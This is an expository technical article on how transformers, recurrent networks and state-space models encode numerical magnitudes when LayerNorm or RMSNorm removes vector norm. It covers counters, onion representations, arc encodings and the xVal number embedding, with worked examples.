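# How neural networks encode numerical magnitudes when normalisation removes vector norm

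## Activation vectors, and what a normalisation layer removes from them

Language models often have to work out numerical facts about text, such as how many characters a line already holds, which of two prices is higher, or how far back in a paragraph a name occurred. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that has no separate place to store such numbers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds an activation vector for each one, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Any quantity the model computes with must be encoded somewhere in these vectors.

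Transformers can make little direct use of an activation vector's length to encode the size of a number, although a longer vector for a larger number seems a natural encoding. Each part of the network receives its input through a normalisation layer, which rescales every vector to the same length, or norm. The network therefore needs to encode quantities in a way that the rescaling preserves. Several such encodings are possible, and researchers have only partly established which of them trained models use.

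### The residual stream

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer that add their outputs to the vector passing through. If a vector h enters a block, the attention sublayer adds a vector a, the feed-forward network computes a vector m from h + a, and the block outputs h + a + m. Unrolled over all the blocks, this recursion gives the vector at any depth as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, 2026). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea that Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

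Attention is the sublayer that moves information between tokens. It has several heads, and in each head learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much weight the other token gets. A softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. The feed-forward network applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map to each token's vector separately.

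All sublayers add their outputs to one shared vector, so different pieces of information have to occupy different directions in it. *Talking Heads* examined two language models and found that they write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream, and that later layers read them from those subspaces.

### Two formulas and a sphere

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to speed up and stabilise training. For a vector x with d coordinates, in the form transformers now use, it is

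LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + b

μ is the mean of the coordinates, σ² is their average squared deviation from that mean, **1** is the vector of all ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors, the same for every token. The constant ε prevents division by zero when all coordinates are equal, and its default in PyTorch is 10⁻⁵.

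Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and the centring. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

(Their own formula has no ε, but implementations add one.)

For x = (3, 4, 0, 0), with the gain set to one and ε ignored, the squares sum to 25, their mean is 6.25, and the root mean square is 2.5, so the output is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). For (30, 40, 0, 0), the root mean square is 25 and the output is the same. The two vectors have norms 5 and 50, but this difference is lost to everything downstream of the layer. LayerNorm also gives both vectors the same output, about (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98), because multiplying x by a positive number multiplies μ and σ by that number too, and the factor cancels. A negative factor flips the sign of the output, so the output still distinguishes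 opposite directions.

Geometrically, both formulas project x onto a sphere. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) derive this for LayerNorm in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. The coordinates of x − μ**1** sum to zero, so this vector is perpendicular to the all-ones vector **1**, and subtracting the mean removes the component of x along **1**. The standard deviation σ equals the norm of x − μ**1** divided by √d, so dividing by σ leaves a vector of norm exactly √d. Before gain and bias are applied, all LayerNorm outputs therefore lie where a sphere of radius √d meets the hyperplane perpendicular to **1**, a surface of d − 2 dimensions. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean and maps x to √d · x/‖x‖, which can lie anywhere on the full sphere of d − 1 dimensions. RMSNorm thus discards one number per vector, its norm, while LayerNorm discards two, the mean and the norm of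 the centred vector.

A radius of √d keeps the typical coordinate near size one however wide the network is. Zhang and Sennrich also tried dividing by the plain Euclidean norm, which gives a sphere of radius 1. On an English–German translation test, their recurrent network scored 20.7 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, where higher is better) with this method, compared with 21.7 without normalisation and 22.4 with RMSNorm.

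Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, points out that the constant ε in the denominator puts the outputs just inside the sphere rather than on it. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the shortfall for (3, 4, 0, 0) is under one part in a million, but RMSNorm turns the much shorter vector (0.003, 0.004, 0, 0) into about (0.74, 0.99, 0, 0) instead of (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The outputs for very short vectors would therefore keep some information about norm. Riechers expects most vectors in practice to land very near the surface.

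Gain and bias then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and shift its centre, but they cannot restore the norm. Gupta and colleagues explain this by comparing LayerNorm with batch normalisation, an older method that uses one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, taken over many examples. A network could learn a gain and bias that undo those, but LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for each vector, and no fixed set of 2d learned numbers can restore them all.

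Most commonly, a linear map W follows the normalisation. In that arrangement the gain does not widen the range of functions the network can compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that the gain only rescales the columns of W, so W could have absorbed it. The gain still helps training. When they removed the gains from a model with 0.12 billion parameters, the final loss rose by about 0.028, and retuning the learning rate reduced the increase to about 0.015.

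Normalisation discards information, but dividing by a norm is also a nonlinear operation that a network can use. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* with the exclusive-or problem, where the points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one class, (0,1) and (1,0) belong to the other, and no straight line separates the classes. Rotating the points by 45 degrees and keeping only the horizontal coordinate puts the first class at 0 and the second at ±0.71. If every point is then given a vertical coordinate of 0.5 and rescaled to norm 1, the first class ends up at height 1 and the second at height 0.58, so a single threshold separates them. The added constant makes this possible by converting the horizontal coordinate into an angle.

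### Why the mean matters little

Centring changes (3, 4, 0, 0) a lot, but it does almost nothing to the vectors in a real model, which have thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and measured the angle between each residual stream vector and the all-ones vector before normalisation. The angle averaged 90 degrees, with very little spread, in every model except GPT-2 XL. The small spread matters because large positive and negative components along the all-ones vector would also average out to 90 degrees.

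Training with LayerNorm does not seem to be why the vectors are nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. The Llama models in the sample use RMSNorm, which does no centring, and their vectors were just as close to perpendicular. Gupta and colleagues also trained matched pairs of models with up to a billion parameters, one with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm, and found the same angles throughout training. The vectors were also at about 90 degrees to arbitrarily chosen vectors. So the all-ones direction looks like any other direction, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, a random vector's component along **1** is typically about 1/64 of its norm, and deleting that component shortens the vector by roughly 0.01%.

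*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a second argument by showing, without relying on measurement, that centring can move out of the normalisation layer into the weights before it. If every column of a weight matrix sums to zero, the matrix's outputs have zero mean. Multiplying any matrix W by I − **11**ᵀ/m, where m is the number of outputs, gives it this property. A sum of zero-mean vectors also has zero mean, so the residual stream does too if everything added to it has been centred. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same function on zero-mean input. Many LayerNorms in widely used networks can therefore be replaced with RMSNorm without changing the model's predictions. The replacement makes the whole model 2% to 12% faster.

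Guo and colleagues cite older work suggesting that centring helps optimisation, which is a separate question from what a network can compute. Evidence from trained networks indicates that any such benefit is small. With a recurrent network, Zhang and Sennrich found that translation scores using RMSNorm, which omits centring, were within 0.2 BLEU of those using LayerNorm on both test sets. When considering how networks encode quantities, we can ignore the loss of the mean, but the loss of the norm is serious.

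### Where the normalisation sits

How serious the loss of norm is depends on where the normalisation layer sits. The earliest transformers used post-normalisation, Norm(x + f(x)), where x is the residual stream vector and f is an attention or feed-forward sublayer. This rescales the stream itself after every addition. Most later models use pre-normalisation, x + f(Norm(x)), which rescales only the copy of x that the sublayer reads and leaves x itself unchanged. For example, a stream vector (30, 40, 0, 0) reaches the sublayer as (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), but the sublayer's output is added to (30, 40, 0, 0).

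In a pre-normalised transformer, the residual stream keeps its norm, which usually grows with depth, but no sublayer has direct access to it. Neither does the final map that produces the model's predictions, because the stream is normalised once more before it. The norm still has some indirect influence through the sum x + f(Norm(x)), because a given addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

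Newer models add further normalisation layers. The open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use Peri-LN, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*). Normalising the output limits how much any one sublayer can add to the stream. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalise the queries and keys inside attention, according to Wang and colleagues. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents experimental designs that hold the stream at a constant norm through all layers, so the norm cannot carry any information.

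### Magnitude and rotation

The word "magnitude" causes confusion in this literature because people use it for the size of the number represented, the norm of the activation vector, and the coefficient of one component, which is how far the vector extends along a particular direction. For example, a model that records a count along the second axis may represent a count of 12 with the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), whose norm is 5 and whose coefficient along that axis is 4. Using "magnitude" only for the number is clearer.

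RMSNorm removes a vector's norm, but an increase in one coefficient still changes the output unless the rest of the vector grows in proportion. If the second coefficient of (3, 4, 0, 0) doubles to 8 and the others stay the same, RMSNorm returns about (0.70, 1.87, 0, 0). The doubling is visible but compressed, since the coefficient's normalised value rises only from 1.60 to 1.87. If the whole vector doubles to (6, 8, 0, 0), the coefficient also rises from 4 to 8, but the output does not change.

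"Rotation" has a similar problem. When the coefficient went from 4 to 8, the angle between the vector and the first axis rose from 53 to 69 degrees because one component grew, not because a rotation was applied. According to a formula from Zhang, Su and colleagues, adding an update at right angles to the current vector and then rescaling turns the vector by arctan β, where β is the size of the update relative to the vector's norm. The angle therefore stays below 90 degrees, however large β becomes.

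Multiplying a vector by a rotation matrix keeps its norm fixed and can turn it through any angle. Applying the same matrix to several vectors preserves the angles between them. Some transformers rotate queries and keys to mark the positions of tokens.

The third process that changes an angle, and the only one that wraps around, is movement around a circular code, where each value is a point on a circle. Seven evenly spaced points for the days of the week would sit about 51 degrees apart, and seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday. If one component keeps growing while another stays fixed, the vector never returns to its starting direction, so it cannot represent a cycle in this way.

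### Directions as features

Most work on what activation vectors contain starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form holds that many of the features a model uses, such as the language of a text or whether a statement is true, correspond to directions in activation space, and that the coefficient along a direction gives the feature's strength. The strong form holds that all or practically all features do, and that the model's computation consists of operations on these one-dimensional features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* names the hypothesis as one of two ideas behind much recent work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

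Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, found that "linear" is used in at least three distinct senses. For quantities, the difference between writing a feature linearly and reading it linearly matters a good deal. A model may write a feature along a direction, but a linear map may be unable to read it back cleanly because other features overlap with it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that if there are m possible features and at most k are active together, the number of dimensions needed to read all of them linearly grows at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k² log m is enough. This lower bound is higher than the classical one for decoding that isn't restricted to linear maps, so linear reading is a stronger assumption than linear writing.

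A linear map that reads the coefficient c of a direction from a normalised vector gets √d · c/‖x‖. This may not matter for a yes-or-no feature, since normalisation preserves the sign of c. It matters more for a count, because ‖x‖ also depends on the rest of the vector, so the map recovers c only if the norm is constant or nearly so.

The strong form has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes features that need more than one dimension, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. The weak form is compatible with this, because circles may coexist with any number of one-dimensional features, and a model may well represent a given quantity in both ways.

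### What probes and interventions can establish

Evidence about these encodings comes mostly from two methods. The first is to fit a probe, which is a usually linear map from activation vectors to the quantity of interest. If the probe predicts well on examples that were not used to fit it, the vectors contain the quantity in a form that this kind of map can extract. However, the quantity may be only a by-product of something else, and the model may never use it. In a pre-normalised transformer, a probe fitted to the raw residual stream may also succeed by using the norm, which no sublayer can read directly. Fitting the probe to normalised vectors avoids this.

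An intervention changes the activation to test whether the output changes as expected under the proposed encoding. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the encoding, at least on that task. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the later version of the same work, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved the model's hidden state along the circle in modular arithmetic problems, and the output changed to match the new position. The experiments used two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. A probe alone could have shown that the days lie on a circle, but not that the model uses the circle to calculate.

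A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may store a second copy of the quantity elsewhere. Normalisation also makes it hard to change one coordinate at a time. In the example above, raising the second coordinate from 4 to 8 also cut the first normalised coordinate from 1.2 to 0.70, even though its original value had not changed. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be the larger second coordinate or the reduction in all the others.

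## Networks without normalisation: storing information in the size of a vector

Before transformers, most neural networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, that summarises what it has read so far. Two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), have no normalisation layer in their standard form, so later computation can use the size of the state as well as its direction. Trained LSTMs use size to count, by letting one component of the state grow, and small trained GRUs use it to store a sequence, by writing each token at a different scale.

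### Counting in LSTM cells

An LSTM keeps its memory in a vector c, the cell state, and updates each coordinate by

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · u_t

The network computes the new content u_t, the forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t from the current token and its previous state. The new content lies between −1 and 1, and the gates lie between 0 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that this lets the coordinate act as a counter. With both gates at 1, the coordinate rises by one if u_t is 1 and falls by one if u_t is −1. With f_t at 1 and i_t at 0, it keeps its value. These settings are all at the ends of their ranges, so the network can reach them with large positive or negative inputs to the activation functions, without fine tuning.

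A GRU has a single gate z_t for both jobs:

h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · u_t

A GRU computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so a coordinate that starts in that range never leaves it. To keep all of the old value and add 1 to it, the GRU would need z_t and 1 − z_t both to equal 1, which is impossible. It can still count over a limited range, for instance by halving a coordinate at every symbol (z_t = ½, u_t = 0). But this requires a precise intermediate gate value, and the GRU has no matching way to double the coordinate to count back down.

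Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten units to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, and plots of its cell state show coordinates rising during the a's and falling during the b's. The GRU made mistakes inside its training range, accepting strings with one extra b once n passed 38. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not quite at their limits. A counter that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b is off by a whole unit after 100 of each.

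*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) supports the negative result by proving that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. It proves the same for simple recurrent networks with ReLU activations, which Weiss and colleagues say can count. The two papers may disagree because they define "finite precision" differently. Weiss and colleagues limit only the number of digits after the point, so a counter can grow forever, which no fixed-size number format allows.

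The plots of cell states are correlational, and *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) shows that neurons can track a count without fully determining it. The networks had to produce as many response tokens as they had seen demonstration tokens, up to 20. In an LSTM with 20 units, two neurons closely tracked the count, but copying their values from one run into another transferred the count only 39.9% of the time. In another LSTM of the same size, copying a single coordinate along a fitted direction succeeded 82.6% of the time. The count was therefore mostly a coefficient along a direction spread over many neurons. GRUs also managed this bounded task. Their states moved step by step along a line during the demonstration and back along a parallel line during the response.

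An LSTM counter stores the count in one coefficient of its cell state, and a linear read-out can recover it. Counting also makes the norm of the cell state grow, but the norm is not how the LSTM encodes the count.

### Onion representations

A GRU limits how large its values can get, but it can still use small values to store information. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found GRUs that encode a token's position by how small its contribution to the hidden state is. They trained the networks on one million random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. The network had to repeat each sequence after a start signal, so its hidden state at that point had to contain every token in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of test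 sequences perfectly.

The obvious solution is to give each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by learning a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network's output changed to the other sequence's tokens at those positions. This worked in the two largest networks and failed in the smaller ones. Subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens accounted for how the medium-sized networks stored sequences, but not those with 48 or 64 units.

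The gates suggested another explanation. In the 1,024-unit network, different coordinates stopped accepting new content abruptly at different positions, so each position left its token in its own coordinates. In the 64-unit network, all coordinates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the same space at a smaller scale. In simplified form, the state after L tokens is

h = e(i₁) + γ·e(i₂) + γ²·e(i₃) + … + γ^(L−1)·e(i_L)

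where e(i) is the vector for token i and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network can reach an inner token only after peeling off the outer ones.

Suppose there are four tokens in two dimensions, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1), and γ = 0.4. The sequence b, a, c gives

h = (0, 1) + 0.4·(1, 0) + 0.16·(−1, 0) = (0.24, 1)

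The first, outermost token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with h. The products are 0.24 for a, 1 for b, −0.24 for c and −1 for d, so the first token is b. Subtracting b leaves (0.24, 0), whose best match is a. Subtracting 0.4·a leaves (−0.16, 0), whose best match is c. The first coordinate of h, 0.24, mixes the second and third tokens, and no linear map can separate them.

Peeling works in this example because γ is below one half. The combined scale of the later layers is then at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the outermost layer's scale of 1. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network on this principle, also with γ = 0.4, and it reached perfect accuracy in all five training runs.

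For the trained GRUs, they had to learn the scales. They fitted a new vector for each token and, for each coordinate of the state, a scale that depends on position j:

s = g·γ^j + β·j + b

Here g, γ, β and b are learned numbers, and b is an offset, not the token b in the example. To replace the token at position j, they added s times the new token's vector minus the old token's vector. In the example, changing the second token from a to d means adding 0.4·(d − a), which turns (0.24, 1) into (−0.16, 0.6). Peeling then gives b, d, c. The table shows the share of cases in which the GRU's output matched the intended sequence exactly.

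| Units in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for adjacent pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a scaled difference of token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

With γ and β both fixed at 1, the scaled intervention reached only 21%, so the learned scales matter. The intervention with learned scales also succeeds in the largest networks, but this does not show that they use onions too, because a separate scale for each coordinate lets the formula imitate coordinates that close one after another. The evidence for onions in the small networks is that the scaled intervention works there while the subspace interventions fail.

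A control makes it unlikely that this failure came from a weakness of the subspace method in small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so they got no feedback on which layer to remove. With 64 units, such a network still solved the task, and swapping the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time.

Probe results from the original 64-unit networks support the same conclusion. A linear probe recovered the full sequence in 1% of cases and a small feed-forward network in 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time recovered it in 97%.

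Small networks probably learn this code because it saves space. Thirty tokens at nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have a well-separated direction in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions. But it needs more numerical precision. At γ = 0.4 the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while the 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008. The GRUs learned onions even in this format, which Csordás and colleagues tentatively attribute to many coordinates storing redundant copies. Tokens in an onion can also only be read in sequence, so it would make a poor general-purpose memory.

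### What the onion result refutes

The result is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one. In the small GRUs, "the token at position 2" has no subspace of its own, although the network uses that information. The result does not contradict the weak form of the hypothesis, which holds that some features are linear, and the larger GRUs provide examples of such features.

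The network writes to the onion linearly, by adding fixed multiples of token vectors, but it needs a nonlinear choice at every layer to read them back. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linearity makes sense only for a specified model, location, feature and dataset. The GRU results support this, since the same task produces an onion at 64 units and separate subspaces at 1,024.

### What would survive normalisation

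RMSNorm keeps the ratios between components but not their absolute sizes. We can derive its effect on these codes from this, but a derivation is not experimental evidence.

With the gain at one, RMSNorm turns the onion (0.24, 1) into about (0.33, 1.38). The second layer is still 0.4 times the size of the first, and b still has the largest dot product, so reading the outermost token works as before. However, removing that token by subtracting b at its original scale now fails, because it leaves (0.33, 0.38), which again matches b best, although the next token should be a. The correct amount to subtract is 1.38·b, and the factor 1.38 depends on the norm of the original state.

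RMSNorm makes some sequences impossible to tell apart. The sequences b, b b and b b b give the vectors (0, 1), (0, 1.4) and (0, 1.56), which differ only in norm, so RMSNorm maps all three to (0, 1.41). A third coordinate with a constant value of 1 would solve the problem, because RMSNorm preserves the ratio of the second coordinate to the third, which would be 1, 1.4 or 1.56.

The design of the peeling probe used by Csordás and colleagues fits this derivation. The probe's classifier applies LayerNorm when identifying the outermost token, but the probe subtracts that token from the unnormalised state.

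Normalisation preserves the sign of an LSTM counter and leaves a value of exactly zero unchanged. That is enough to check whether a string has as many b's as a's. A pair of counters at (5, 5) becomes identical to a pair at (50, 50), so a network could detect that the counts are equal but not recover their values. In practice, the test for zero can also fail if another component is very large, since normalisation may then shrink a count of 1 so much that rounding makes it indistinguishable from zero.

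Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that a network can still read a count after normalisation, up to a chosen limit L, using only signs. The network makes 2L + 1 copies of the count and adds a different whole number from −L to L to each. If the count is 3, the copy with −2 added is positive, the copy with −3 is zero and the copy with −4 is negative. Normalisation preserves this pattern, but the number of coordinates needed grows with the limit, so counting to 100 takes 201 coordinates.

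### State-space models

Sarrof and colleagues needed this construction because state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, leave their state unnormalised but normalise what they read from it. The best known of these models is Mamba. Each step multiplies the old state by a decay factor and adds new content. In Mamba, the decay factor and the new content depend only on the current input to the layer, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes.

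A decay factor of 1 gives a counter like the LSTM's. A smaller factor gives something close to an onion, but with the most recent token outermost, because every step shrinks all the earlier ones. Sarrof and colleagues use a factor of ¼ to recover the previous token. That token contributes at least ¼, while all older tokens together contribute less than ⅛, however long the sequence. The newest token always has a scale of about 1, which keeps the norm within fixed limits, so the gap remains after normalisation. With a factor of ½, a long run of older tokens could add up to almost as much as the previous one, and rounding might make the two cases indistinguishable.

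These are proofs about what such models can represent. In experiments, Mamba learned to count but generalised poorly to longer strings. A one-layer Mamba trained on strings of matched brackets up to length 50 scored 100% at those lengths, 63% at lengths 51 to 100 and 14% at 101 to 150. Transformers in an earlier study scored 100% throughout. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that Mamba generalised poorly because its state values grow without limit on this task, since it generalised almost perfectly on tasks that need only bounded values.

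It is less clear whether trained state-space models use onions. Csordás and colleagues thought it plausible that both state-space models and transformers do, but tested neither. Later measurements of Mamba are compatible with the idea but don't establish it. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that hidden-state norms grow as a context repeats, and *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) finds that the influence of earlier tokens fades exponentially faster in Mamba than in the transformer Pythia. Any state that accumulates and decays would behave this way, whether or not the model reads information from the faint layers. Replacing one token at its own scale and seeing the output change to match, as it did in the GRUs, would be stronger evidence.

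## Encoding a quantity as an angle to a reference direction

The constant third coordinate that would keep the onion sequences b, b b and b b b apart after normalisation is a simple case of a more general encoding. If one component of a vector is constant and another grows with a quantity, the vector's direction changes with the quantity. The constant component's direction is the reference direction, and the angle between it and the vector encodes the quantity. After normalisation the possible vectors lie on an arc of a circle, so this is an arc encoding.

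### From a straight line to an arc

Suppose a model represents the quantity n by the vector

h(n) = A + nC

where A is the same for every n, and C is perpendicular to A. As n grows, h(n) moves along a straight line in equal steps. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, study a one-layer attention model of this kind that counts the spaces in a text. A marker token at the end of the text contributes A, and every space adds another C.

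Let ω be the norm of C divided by the norm of A. By Pythagoras, h(n) has norm ‖A‖√(1 + ω²n²). Dividing by this norm leaves a component of 1/√(1 + ω²n²) along A and a component of ωn/√(1 + ω²n²) along C. These are the cosine and the sine of the angle

θ = arctan(ωn)

so the normalised vector sits at angle θ from the reference direction. The factor √d in RMSNorm and LayerNorm does not affect the angle, and with LayerNorm A and C stand for the vectors after centring. If C is not perpendicular to A, the vector still turns from the direction of A towards the direction of C as n grows, but the whole sweep covers the angle between A and C instead of 90 degrees.

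One more unit turns the vector by about

ω/(1 + ω²n²)

radians, the derivative of θ with respect to n. The table works this out for ω = 0.01, which means that a single unit of the quantity is a hundredth as long as the reference component. The last column gives the result of a linear read-out, a map that measures the component along C and rescales it so that small quantities come out right. Its output is n/√(1 + ω²n²).

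| Quantity n | Angle to the reference direction | Turn for one more unit | Linear read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.57° | 0 |
| 20 | 11.3° | 0.55° | 19.6 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.29° | 70.7 |
| 300 | 71.6° | 0.057° | 94.9 |
| 1,000 | 84.3° | 0.006° | 99.5 |
| 10,000 | 89.4° | 0.00006° | 99.995 |

With ω = 0.01, all quantities from 1,000 to infinity share the last 5.7 degrees of the arc. They would still be distinct in exact arithmetic, since n equals tan θ divided by ω, and normalisation preserves tan θ, which is the component along C divided by the component along A. But a linear map cannot divide one component by another, so it recovers n well only near the start of the arc, where the curve is almost straight. Shaffy and colleagues bound its error by ω²n³/2. At the same ω, rounding the linear read-out to the nearest whole number gives the correct count up to 21 but fails at 22, where the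 read-out is 21.49.

### Range against resolution

A smaller ω keeps more quantities near the straight part of the arc but brings neighbouring quantities closer together. Shaffy and colleagues show that the read-out's weights must grow in proportion to 1/ω for its output to still change by one between neighbouring quantities.

Larger weights amplify noise as well as signal, and rounding or interference from other features adds some noise to every activation. If that noise shifts the angle by 0.001 radians (0.057 degrees) and ω = 0.01, the error in the quantity is 0.1 near 0, 0.2 near 100, 1 near 300 and 10 near 1,000. Even a nonlinear read-out cannot avoid this error, because it has to recover the quantity from the same angle. If neighbouring whole numbers must be at least 0.001 radians apart, the encoding works up to 300.

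Changing ω extends the range only to a point. With ω = 0.1, the first steps are ten times larger, but the steps fall below the limit at a quantity of about 100. With ω = 0.001, the first step is already at the limit. The best choice is ω = 0.002, which gives a range of 500. For a smallest usable step of δ radians, the formula for the turn gives a maximum range of 1/(2δ), with ω set so that the largest quantity sits at 45 degrees. This leaves the angles between 45 and 90 degrees unused. Points spaced evenly along the full arc could represent about three times as many values, but equal steps along a straight line do not produce even spacing on the arc.

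The encoding looks better when proportional differences matter more than absolute ones. A 10% increase in n turns the vector by roughly 2.9 degrees at n = 100, and by 0.57 degrees at both n = 10 and n = 1,000 (again with ω = 0.01). Sensitivity to proportional change peaks at n = 1/ω and falls off equally on either side on a logarithmic scale. An arc is therefore best suited to quantities within a window around 1/ω, since proportional differences are hard to distinguish far above or below it.

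### xVal

Designers of number embeddings have encountered this curve in practice. Language models usually split a number into several tokens, such as groups of digits, and learn a separate vector for each token. *XVAL* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's learned embedding u by the number's value x, so 3 becomes 3u and −0.5 becomes −0.5u. A separate output, trained on squared error, lets the model answer with a single number.

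On its own, xu would keep only the sign of x after the first normalisation layer. Their model, however, follows GPT-2 in adding a vector p to each embedding to mark the token's position. This vector does not depend on x, so it acts as a reference direction. Golkar and colleagues work out the result for the case where u and p are perpendicular and both have norm 1. The component along u after normalisation is

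x/√(1 + x²)

which is the linear read-out from before with ω = 1. It equals 0.71 for x = 1, 0.89 for x = 2, 0.981 for x = 5 and 0.986 for x = 6. Going from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 45 degrees, and going from 5 to 6 turns it by less than 2. In bfloat16, whose steps just below 1 are about 0.004, a coordinate holding this component would round to the same number for 6 and 7.

Training could have changed the shape of this curve considerably, since u and p can take other lengths and angles. Golkar and colleagues therefore plotted the component along u in a trained model. It approximately followed the formula, up to a constant factor, and the curves for different positions were nearly identical. Because the curve has a limited useful range, they rescale all numbers in their data to lie between −5 and 5 before training. They list this range among the method's shortcomings, since very large numbers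 saturate the normalisation and very small ones have a negligible effect on the model. They suggest Fourier features of the number's logarithm as a possible solution.

Within its range, the encoding worked well. In one experiment, the models predicted the next surface temperature at 60 to 90 weather stations. xVal had an error of 1.75 after 9 hours of training, compared with 2.14 after 19 hours for the best of four text-based encodings trained on the same number of samples. In another experiment, the models inferred the size of a planet's orbit from its simulated path. For sizes that did not occur in training, xVal's error was 0.0010 and the next best was 0.0076. For sizes that did occur, three of the four text-based encodings were more than ten times as accurate as xVal. The compressed arc may have reduced xVal's precision there, but xVal also changed how the model outputs numbers, and these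 comparisons do not separate the effects of the two changes.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, reject xVal as a general encoding because of the rescaling. They want a language model to handle numbers with up to 15 significant digits and absolute values from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Rescaling that range to the interval from −5 to 5 would map the number 1 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which p would completely outweigh. One of their nine requirements for a number encoding is that it stay bounded and keep its information under LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Fourier embeddings meet this requirement because their norm is constant. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues instead propose encoding the bits of the number's floating-point representation, so no part of the vector has to grow with the number.

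### Several arcs at different scales

The range problem is harder for time-series models. Temperatures vary by tens of degrees and altitudes by thousands of metres, and a model trained on many kinds of data has to handle both. *NuTime* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2023), a transformer for such data, divides each series into short windows and takes the shape, mean and standard deviation of each window as input. The shapes are on a common scale, but the means and standard deviations can have almost any size.

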